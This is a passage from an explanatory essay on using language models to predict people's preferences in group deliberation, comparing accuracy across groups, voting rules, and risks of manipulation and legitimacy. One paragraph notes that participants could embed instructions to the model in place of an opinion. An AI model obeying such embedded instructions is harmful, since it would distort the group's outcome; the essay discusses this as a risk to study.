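Better information narrowed all three gaps. The last column shows that people in some groups changed more of their answers within two weeks, so a model that captured every group's views equally well would still score lower for those groups. Comparing each group's accuracy with how consistently its members repeated their own answers is therefore a fairer test than requiring equal accuracy.

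Some gaps didn't narrow, and the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. The gap by race was between 1.8 and 3.6 points depending on the method, and was significantly larger with interviews alone than with demographics. Men and women differed by less than one point. This measure subtracts the worst group's score from the best group's, so chance alone will make it positive, and small gaps are weak evidence of real differences between groups.

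Peng and colleagues' digital twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. All six of Gudiño and colleagues' models predicted college-educated participants better than others, even after the researchers balanced the number of people from each group in the training data.

The political pattern is less consistent across studies. Gudiño and colleagues' models predicted liberals better than conservatives or centrists, while the digital twins predicted moderates best. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) cites several earlier findings that models reflect liberal attitudes more accurately than conservative ones. With Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues found almost no systematic lean to either side, so this may partly be a problem with older models. But predictions can be inaccurate without leaning to one side on average, and the 5.2-point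 accuracy gap by ideology remained.

Reward models, which are closer to the Habermas Machine's predictor, have similar weaknesses. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) found that they matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompting them to take a group's perspective wasn't enough to fix this.

### People who write little, or write differently

Some evidence suggests that shorter answers make predictions worse. Blair and Larson used 42 people's opinions on abortion and their ratings of five statements. They measured how likely a small Llama model was to produce each statement as a paraphrase of each person's opinion, then compared these likelihoods with the ratings. The correlation was fairly low even with the full opinions, and it fell as they cut the opinions to three-quarters, half and a quarter of their length.

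When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. But the remaining text was still about 1,300 words long, some 20 times the length of the average opinion in the Habermas Machine experiments. The first few hundred words from a person may improve accuracy far more than the last few thousand.

Both experiments shortened the same people's answers, so neither measures how accurate the predictions are for people who choose to write only one sentence. Such people may have put their whole view into that sentence, or may have no settled view to predict. This part of Tessler and colleagues' worry is therefore plausible but untested.

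*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found lower accuracy for non-standard English, though in a different task. It tested 17 reward models on pairs of chatbot replies with a known preferred reply, using software to translate the prompts and replies into African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. The loss could be larger or smaller in a group decision, where a participant's opinion might be in dialect while the candidate statements are in standard English. Translated text is also an imperfect substitute for what people actually write.

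### Unusual combinations of views

Suppose Nora is conservative on most issues but wants higher taxes to pay for libraries. A model that relies on her general outlook will probably get the library question wrong. Park and colleagues' results suggest that this happens often. Across the survey questions, the average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 for real people, 0.57 for simulations based on demographics, and 0.38 for those based on interviews and surveys. The simulated people, both conservative and liberal, followed their ideology too consistently.

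*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found the same pattern in three US political surveys. Simulated members of a party differed from each other less than real members do. Making the answers more random didn't help, which makes sense, because randomness would make Nora differ from her party in arbitrary ways rather than in the ways she actually does. Giving each simulated person stable differences from their party did help, but only on issues mentioned in that person's description. A description of Nora's unusual view on taxes wouldn't help predict an unusual view on immigration.

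These measurements cover whole samples and don't measure accuracy for people like Nora specifically. But if a model predicts views that are too consistent, its errors will fall mainly on people whose views cut across party lines.

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, participants who thought their opinion differed from most people's received lower scores for how well the summaries represented them, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fine-tuned model predicted these scores. The gap is in what the summaries covered, and it doesn't show whether the model was less accurate for these participants.

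### When everyone's prediction is wrong in the same direction

Shifting every prediction towards the same default can produce larger errors for some people than for others. Suppose a language model's default rating for Sunday opening is 5, and each prediction moves 30% of the way from the person's true rating towards that default. Ana's 7 becomes 6.4, Ben's 5 stays the same and Chloe's 1 becomes 2.2. Chloe has the largest error because her rating is furthest from the default. The correlation between true and predicted ratings across the three people is still a perfect 1, so these errors can't be detected from the correlation alone.

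Errors of this kind also behave differently in large groups. If each person's error is independent, some predictions are too high and others too low, and they largely cancel out in the average. A shared error doesn't cancel. If individual errors have a typical size σ and a fraction ρ of their variance is common to everybody, the typical error in the average of *n* predictions is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

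If the prediction errors for individuals have a standard deviation of 1 and are independent, the average prediction for 100 people is typically off by 0.1. If a quarter of the error variance is shared across people, the average is typically off by 0.51, which is no better than averaging four independent predictions. Increasing the group to 10,000 people only reduces this to 0.50.

Peng and colleagues' results look much more like the second case. Their studies averaged about 700 participants, yet the twins' average answer differed from the real people's average by 0.35 standard deviations. They estimate that a sample of about ten real people would give an equally accurate average.

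The twins' answers also varied less than the real ones for 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were closer to the answers the model gave with no personal information (an average difference of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the answers of the people they represented (0.252). They showed more acceptance of hiring algorithms than those people's answers did, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. If a group used such predictions to set rules for AI, they would misrepresent many members' views in the same direction.

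Richer information about a person and a newer model seem to weaken the pull toward generic answers. Park and colleagues compared their simulations with answers that Claude Opus 5.5 gave without any information about the person. Simulations based on demographics matched these generic answers 75% of the time and the real person's answers 61% of the time. Simulations based on interviews and surveys matched the generic answers 64% of the time and the real person's 73%.

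A bias shared across everyone's predictions is harmless if it raises all predicted ratings equally, because the statements stay in the same order. It matters when the model favours a certain kind of statement, such as a cautious compromise.

### Can better training or more questions close the gaps?

Tessler and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, fine-tuning the preference model on data from a wider range of people. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model with public weights, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, above that of Claude Opus 5.5. Fine-tuning with demographics alone gave only 62.2%, so training didn't make up for having less information about the person. The fine-tuned model also further reduced most of the distortions, including the excessive consistency of political views.

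However, it had learned from other people's answers to the same questions it was predicting, and no such answers exist for a newly written statement. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on their participants' earlier data, its accuracy on the new studies remained modest. Higher average accuracy also needn't narrow the gaps in accuracy between people, since a model can improve mostly for those it already predicts well.

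Tessler and colleagues also propose that the system ask a clarifying question when it is unsure what someone prefers. The gaps were smaller when the information was richer, which supports this proposal, and the results on party members suggest that the question should be about the issue at hand. But a system that asks only when it is unsure will miss the mistakes it is confident about. The Polis team's model was very confident in most of its predictions, and the team warned that it might systematically misrepresent groups with unconventional combinations of views.

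Showing people their predicted rankings could also catch confident but wrong predictions. It might especially help people who find it hard to write their opinions, because they could correct a ranking by moving statements up or down instead of writing. There is no direct evidence yet that this narrows the gaps in accuracy between people, and few Habermolt users have corrected their agents.

A single group would struggle to find out whether any of these remedies had worked. When accuracy is around 75%, an organiser would need roughly 1,200 independent predictions with known answers from each of two subgroups to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy between them. A deliberation with 100 members can't supply that many, so developers have to run the targeted tests by pooling results from many groups.

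## What do wrong predictions do to the group's decision?

A wrong prediction changes the decision only when the vote is close. In the library committee's vote, Sunday opening wins under the Schulze method because Ana and Ben both rank it first. The table shows the outcome if a preference model predicts the exact reverse of Chloe's ranking, and if it predicts Chloe's ranking correctly but swaps Ana's top two statements, which she rated 7 and 6.

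| | Chloe's ranking reversed | Ana's top two swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the wrong order | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Sunday against Books | 3 to 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Sunday against Roof | 3 to 0 | 2 to 1 |
| Books against Roof | 1 to 2 | 2 to 1 |
| Winner | Sunday | Books |

A small error in the prediction for Ana changes which statement the group chooses, but even the worst possible prediction for Chloe does not. In a larger group, the predicted margin gives a rough idea of the risk. If the model predicts that 60 of 100 members prefer one statement to another, at least 11 of those 60 predictions must be wrong for the majority to actually prefer the other statement.

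### Which voting rules withstand random errors?

While working on the food donation project, Kahng, Lee and colleagues looked for voting rules that are likely to give the same result on predicted rankings as on true ones (*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, 2019).

They assume that each participant has a true ranking and that the model's prediction varies randomly around it. Under this assumption, called the Mallows model, a predicted ranking with *d* pairs in the wrong order has probability proportional to $\varphi^d$, where $\varphi$ is between 0 and 1. When $\varphi$ is 0.25, a ranking with one wrong pair is a quarter as likely as the correct ranking, and one with two wrong pairs is a sixteenth as likely. Most errors therefore reverse statements that are next to each other in the true ranking. With this $\varphi$, a prediction puts someone's second choice above their first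 20% of the time, but their fifth above their first only about 1% of the time.

Under this assumption, Kahng and colleagues prove that Borda count withstands the errors at any pairwise accuracy above 50%. If the true average Borda scores of two options are far enough apart, the chance of putting them in the wrong order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. For example, if the upper limit on that chance were 35% with ten voters, it would be 0.003% with 100. The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so an organiser can't use it to calculate how far apart the scores need to be. In their experiments, mistakes quickly became rare as the gap grew, whatever the true preferences looked like.

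Rules that follow consistent majorities, such as the Schulze method, don't have this property. Kahng and colleagues construct a case with clear margins in which any such rule is likely to reverse a pair. In an invented example of how this can happen, 100 residents judge five statements. Of these residents, 55 rank Sunday first and Evenings second, while 45 rank Evenings first and Sunday last, so Sunday wins by 55 to 45. With φ at 0.25, the model swaps the two statements for about 11 of the 55, because they are next to each other in those rankings, but for hardly any of the 45. The predicted vote is therefore about 56 to 44 for Evenings.

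On the true rankings, Borda count gives Evenings 345 points and Sunday 220, and prediction errors barely change that lead. The lead is stable because Borda count gives more weight to pairs that are far apart in someone's ranking, and the model usually predicts those pairs correctly. But Evenings is not the majority's first choice, so this stability doesn't help a group that wants that choice to win.

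Borda count also handles near copies of a candidate badly, which matters when a language model writes the candidates. In the committee of five from the first section, three members ranked Sunday, Books, Roof and two ranked Books, Roof, Sunday, so Books won by 7 points to 6. If the model adds a second version of Sunday and everyone ranks it directly below the original, Sunday wins by 11 to 9. The Schulze method avoids this problem, so an organiser has to decide whether prediction errors or near copies are the bigger risk.

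The result on Borda count also depends on errors being independent across people and equally frequent for everyone. Language models often err in the same direction for many people, as Peng and colleagues found with their digital twins, and adding voters doesn't cancel these shared errors.

### How unfair can a slate become?

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia make no assumption about the pattern of the errors, only about their size. They extend generative social choice to a slate with a word limit, such as 160 words in total, instead of a fixed number of statements. A group that makes up a fifth of the participants is entitled to a fifth of the words. Four numbers describe how far the model's answers can be from perfect:

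- β is the largest gap between a predicted rating and the true one, for any participant and any statement.
- γ is the share of the possible support that a generated statement is sure to get. If the best statement would have 50 supporters and γ is 0.8, the generated one has at least 40.
- δ is the number of points by which those supporters may rate the generated statement below the level the procedure asked for.
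- μ covers length. GPT-4o tends to write fewer words than the limit allows, so it can miss a good statement that needs all of them. If μ is 0.9, its search is reliable only for statements up to 90% of the limit.

Perfect answers correspond to β and δ of 0 and γ and μ of 1.

The procedure starts at the top of the rating scale and works down. At each level, it generates statements of various lengths and counts how many participants are predicted to rate each one at that level or higher. If the supporters of the most popular statement are together entitled to at least as many words as it contains, the procedure adds the statement and assigns those supporters to it. The procedure doesn't require the values of the four numbers.

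With imperfect answers, some groups may still have complaints under balanced justified representation. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no complaint remains from a group that is at least 1/(γμ) times the usual size and whose members all rate their assigned statement more than 2β + δ points below θ, the lowest rating that anyone in the group gives the alternative. Suppose β and δ are both 1, γ is 0.8 and μ is 0.9. If a group would normally need 20 members to complain, the proof rules out complaints only from groups of at least 28 whose members all rate their assigned statement more than three points below θ.

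β counts twice because the procedure relies on predicted ratings at two stages. Suppose 20 people would all rate a statement 5, β is 1 and the other answers are perfect. The model may predict a 4 for each of them, so the procedure might not recognise their support until it has worked down to level 4. By then it may have assigned one of them to a different statement with a predicted rating of 4, which that person would really rate 3. They end up two points below the 5 they could have had. The generated statement can itself be δ points worse than the best one, which adds the last term.

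Boehmer and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee a loss below 2β + δ from the same answers. Their proof builds on the fact that, if β is 1, a predicted rating of 2 is compatible with true ratings of 1 and 3. When every prediction is 2, the answers can't distinguish a statement that a group rates 3 from one that it rates 1. Their lower limit on group size is slightly looser, but it approaches 1/(γμ) as the number of statements grows.

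The guarantee is hard to apply because β is the worst error, not the typical one. In the abortion survey, GPT-4o's predictions missed by 0.93 points on average, which implies only that β is at least 0.93. If a single prediction were off by three points, 2β would be at least 6, the full width of the 0-to-6 scale, and the theorem would rule out nothing. The survey also tested only five statements, but β must bound the errors on every statement the system might consider. Boehmer and colleagues don't prove a version for average errors, which are the kind researchers can measure.

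### What happened in simulations

To measure the damage ordinary errors do, Boehmer and colleagues simulated 60 participants with random opinions on five issues. Each statement took a position on some or all of the issues, so they could list every possible statement and calculate exactly how each participant would rate it. They then added errors, either at random or in the most harmful way they allowed. The table shows results for 100 simulated groups at each error level. "Small" means that β and δ are 1 and γ and μ are 0.85.

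| Errors | Average utility, random | Average utility, harmful | Slates with a valid complaint, random | Slates with a valid complaint, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.49 | 4.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Small | 4.26 | 4.01 | 45 | 68 |
| Medium | 3.44 | 2.73 | 100 | 100 |
| Large | 2.95 | 2.46 | 100 | 100 |

Small random errors lowered participants' average utility by only about 5%, yet nearly half the slates broke the exact fairness rule. The violations were much milder than the theorem allows. Some error is therefore tolerable if an organiser needs a reasonably good slate, but not if they want to tell every group that it has no valid complaint.

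The procedure requests statements at the current rating level and at every higher one. A reduced version requests them only at the current level, so it discards a statement it has just requested if each supporter's predicted rating is slightly too low. With small random prediction errors, the reduced version produced 65 unfair slates, compared with 45 for the full procedure.

### PROSE and the problem of scoring it

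Boehmer and colleagues used GPT-4o to build PROSE, a working version of the procedure. It needs only some text from each person, with no questionnaire or example ratings. They found that GPT-4o rates short, generic statements too favourably, so PROSE has it give each statement two scores from 1 to 6, one for how far the person would agree with it and one for how much of the person's own detail it contains. A statement loses up to one point for lack of detail.

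They tested PROSE on three sets of 80 patient reviews of medicines and on 41 people's suggestions from a Polis conversation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The slates had room for two to four words per person. They compared PROSE with two versions of a single prompt, a clustering method, and a version of PROSE with five statements of any length. In the table, a complaint means that one of 100 test statements would have given some group a valid objection to the slate.

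| Dataset | PROSE, mean utility | Best alternative | PROSE, complaints | Fewest for an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraceptive, all ratings equally common | 3.42 | 3.14 | 19% | 30% |
| Contraceptive, mainly extreme and middle ratings | 3.87 | 3.28 | 14% | 23% |
| Weight-loss drug | 3.39 | 3.20 | 10% | 17% |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 3.06 | 5% | 13% |

PROSE had the higher mean in all 16 comparisons, and in 14 of them the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This was even though the scoring gave the single-prompt slates an advantage by matching people to those slates' statements as favourably as possible.

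GPT-4o predicted the utilities in both columns, and no person rated any of these slates. Boehmer and colleagues didn't want to grade PROSE with the predictor it had used to choose statements, so they wrote a second prompt in which GPT-4o reasons step by step before giving a score. They checked both predictors on 51 Polis users, comparing the average scores for five statements each user had voted for and five they had voted against. Each predictor gave a higher average score to the statements the user had voted for in 84% of cases.

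The two predictors agreed much less about the size of the difference. The researchers calculated the gap between the two averages for each user, and the correlation between the two predictors' gaps was only 0.13. They present this as evidence that the scoring was independent, and it does make it less likely that PROSE won by fitting its own predictor. But if both predictors measured well how strongly each person favours one set of statements over another, their gaps should have correlated more strongly. At least one predictor must measure strength noisily, so the mean utilities in the table, which depend on strength as well as direction, may be unreliable. Both predictors also come from the same language model, so they may share its biases.

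A human reader might be less satisfied with the slates. One of the contraceptive slates, for example, has 14 statements. Two of them differ only in whether the initial side effects "settle down" or "subside", and the last is the single word "Disappointing."

### Choosing one statement from an unlimited supply

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) also study the Habermas Machine's task of finding one statement for everybody. They object that the Schulze method lets a slim majority completely override a minority. If a model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and 51% of the group slightly prefer the insult, the insult wins. The number of neutral statements makes no difference because adding copies of a statement doesn't affect the method's result.

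Their alternative gives every group a veto in proportion to its size. A group that makes up 30% of the members can block a statement if there is a set containing more than 70% of the possible statements, all of which everyone in the group prefers. A minority of 10% could therefore block the insult, because they prefer 99% of the other statements to it. With an unlimited supply of statements, the percentages refer to what a language model is likely to write. If $p(S)$ is the probability that a new statement falls in the set *S*, a group *T* out of *n* members blocks a statement when all of *T* prefer everything in *S* to it and

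$$p(S) > 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \varepsilon$$

The number ε is a margin of tolerance. The smallest ε at which nobody can block a statement measures how far the statement is from common ground, so a lower value is better.

To find such a statement, Chooi and colleagues generate a large batch, then repeatedly pick a member at random, ask for their least favourite of the remaining statements, and delete it. The last statement left is the winner. They prove that the required batch size doesn't depend on the size of the group, and that no method can succeed with substantially fewer questions in the worst case. For an ε of 0.1 and 95% certainty, their formula gives a batch of about 10,800 statements. If members compared two statements at a time, the process would take about 58 million comparisons.

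No group of people could answer that many questions, so a preference model would have to answer them. But the proofs treat every answer as the person's true preference and have no counterpart to β. The effect of a mistake would depend on when it happened. Early on, a wrong answer removes one statement out of thousands, but in the last round a single prediction about one randomly chosen member determines the winner.

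Far smaller batches may be enough in practice. At least a fraction ε of the statements the model might write is always safe from a veto at tolerance ε. The Habermas Machine's 16 drafts would therefore have at least an 81% chance of including a statement that is safe at ε = 0.1, and 64 drafts would raise this to 99.9%. However, identifying the safe draft takes more information than generating it.

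Chooi and colleagues tested voting rules on simulated people. A language model played 100 characters, who each ranked 100 statements. Each rule picked a winner using the rankings of 20 characters over 20 statements, and the researchers then calculated the winner's ε for the full 100. The table shows the average ε for the topic of abortion.

| Rule | Average ε |
|---|---|
| Proportional veto | 0.0008 |
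| Borda count | 0.0075 |
| Schulze method | 0.0108 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 |

The veto rule was bound to do well because it is designed to find statements with a low ε. Among the familiar rules, Borda count again did better than the Schulze method, but this time because it protects minorities, not because it resists errors. The rules always received the characters' actual rankings, so the test covers only the risk of hearing from too few people.

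A language model also wrote a common-ground statement after reading the 20 samples. It did well for the mixed group, with an average ε of 0.0055. When all the voters were conservative, its average rose to 0.23, worse than a random statement from that group (0.18), while the veto rule's stayed at 0.001. The model apparently wrote for its usual users rather than for the conservative voters.

Proportional vetoes give considerable power to whoever chooses the model and its prompt. Suppose 40 of every 100 statements the model writes favour one side, and a minority of 30% dislikes all 40 equally. To block one of them, the minority would need to prefer more than 70 of the 100 statements to it. At most 60 are better, so the minority can't block any of the 40. Chooi and colleagues accept that members have to find the source of statements acceptable. They suggest, among other things, having the model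 write from the perspective of a randomly chosen member.

### Can participants gain by exaggerating?

The errors so far have come from the model, but participants can also cause them deliberately. On the library committee, Books wins with a mean rating of 5.3 to Sunday's 4.3. Ana prefers Sunday, and if she rates Books 1 instead of her honest 6, its mean drops to 3.7 and Sunday wins. Tessler and colleagues give such manipulation as a reason to avoid rules that weigh the strength of one person's preference against another's.

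A ranking leaves less room for exaggeration, because Ana can't rank Books lower than last. Under the Schulze method, nobody on this committee can gain by misreporting, because Ana and Ben already get their first choice and Chloe already ranks Sunday last.

Rankings don't remove the temptation altogether. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any voting rule that can elect any of three or more options either gives one voter all the power or sometimes rewards a false ranking. Borda count is especially vulnerable because strategic voters can exploit its sensitivity to how far apart two options are in a ranking, the same property that protects it from a model's random errors. In the committee of five, Books beats Sunday by 7 points to 6. If two of the three members who prefer Sunday pretend to like Books least, Books falls to 5 and Sunday wins.

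In the Habermas Machine's simulated election, participants can influence their predicted rankings only through what they write. Converting the scores to ranks limits how much each person's ranking can count, but a person can still try to change its order. For example, someone who could live with Sunday opening might write that it would ruin the library, so that the model ranks every version of it at the bottom.

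A participant's paragraph also goes to the model that writes the candidate statements, and no ranking limits its influence there. An extreme opinion could pull all 16 drafts towards it before anyone votes. Minority opinions also gained weight in the statements revised after the critique stage, so a participant might conclude that harsh criticism will move the statement towards their view.

Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes people give sincere opinions. They expect the effect of an insincere opinion to be hard to predict because the models are complex, though people who use the system repeatedly might learn what works. They call for tests in which people deliberately try to manipulate the system, and for ways to detect insincere opinions or to make honesty the better strategy. However, a model that detects insincerity from how views usually go together could wrongly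 flag a sincere person with an unusual combination of views.

A participant could also write instructions to the model in place of an opinion. Boehmer and colleagues list this among the risks of putting people's comments directly into a prompt. When a model predicts ratings from one person's text at a time, such an instruction can distort only that person's predicted ratings. The writing stage is more vulnerable because it combines many people's texts in one prompt.

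### A real vote as a check

Members of the group rank the Habermas Machine's four finalists themselves, which limits the harm from wrong predictions and makes exaggeration less useful. But the ranking doesn't show whether members would rather adopt none of the four. An organiser could find out by adding "no statement" as a fifth option. Tessler and colleagues describe the system's statements as proposals that participants remain free to reject.

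Predictions can help decide what goes to the vote. Tessler and colleagues suggest keeping the model's uncertainty in the count instead of reducing each person to one best guess. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance that Ana prefers Sunday to Books, a 90% chance that Ben does and a 5% chance that Chloe does. Using one best guess per person, Sunday would win by two to one, but if the three predictions are independent, there is only a 56% chance that the majority prefers Sunday. The organiser could put both statements to the members, or just ask Ana.

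A final vote may not represent the group if few people take part. Most Polis participants never came back for a second session, and those who return to vote may be the ones with the strongest feelings. Predictions at least cover everybody who gave an opinion. Holding the vote in the same session would avoid most of this problem, as would inviting a random sample of members to vote and following up with those who don't reply.

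### Should predicted preferences ever bind a group?

Revel and Pénigaud argue that outputs of this kind should guide a political community but never bind it. They first consider the opposing argument that majority voting is itself a crude picture of what people want. On that view, a government that replaced voting with an instrument that registers people's views in more detail might seem more democratic than the present kind.

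Revel and Pénigaud reply that people can consent to the result of a vote they lost because they can all see how it worked and that each person counted once. Nobody can see how a language model turned a paragraph into a number. Citizens would also lose control over the decision because they couldn't check whether the model had treated everyone's words equally. Nor would the model answer for a bad decision as an official has to, even if it produced a justification on request. Finally, if people came to regard the system as wiser than themselves, they would have no standing to challenge it. Revel and Pénigaud think this would damage the self-respect of citizens who are supposed to govern themselves, even if the decisions were good.

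The objection about consent applies less to some designs than to others. In a footnote, Revel and Pénigaud accept that a table of predicted ratings can help to explain a result. Anyone with the Habermas Machine's predicted rankings could repeat the Schulze count by hand. They still couldn't see how the model arrived at each person's row, but this would matter less to members who could see and correct their own. However, Habermolt users made few corrections, which suggests that many members wouldn't look, and silence is weak evidence of consent.

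The case for letting predictions decide is strongest for choices that nobody would otherwise vote on. The food donation charity has to choose a recipient whenever a donation arrives. Kahng and colleagues point out that people can judge such questions sensibly but don't have time to vote on every one. Without the models, a member of staff would presumably decide alone, so binding predictions give donors, volunteers and recipients more influence. Participants had also each answered about 100 questions on this kind of decision, and the charity can review the pattern of donations and change the system if it goes wrong.

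Adopting a text in the group's name is a different kind of decision. The group makes it once, the wording is new, and the model may have only a paragraph from each member. Boehmer and colleagues say that their own work should at most inform political decisions, not automate them. Once only a few candidate texts remain, asking the members directly also takes little time. At the minute per statement that Bakker and colleagues allowed, each member can read and rank four finalists in about four minutes, whatever the group's size.
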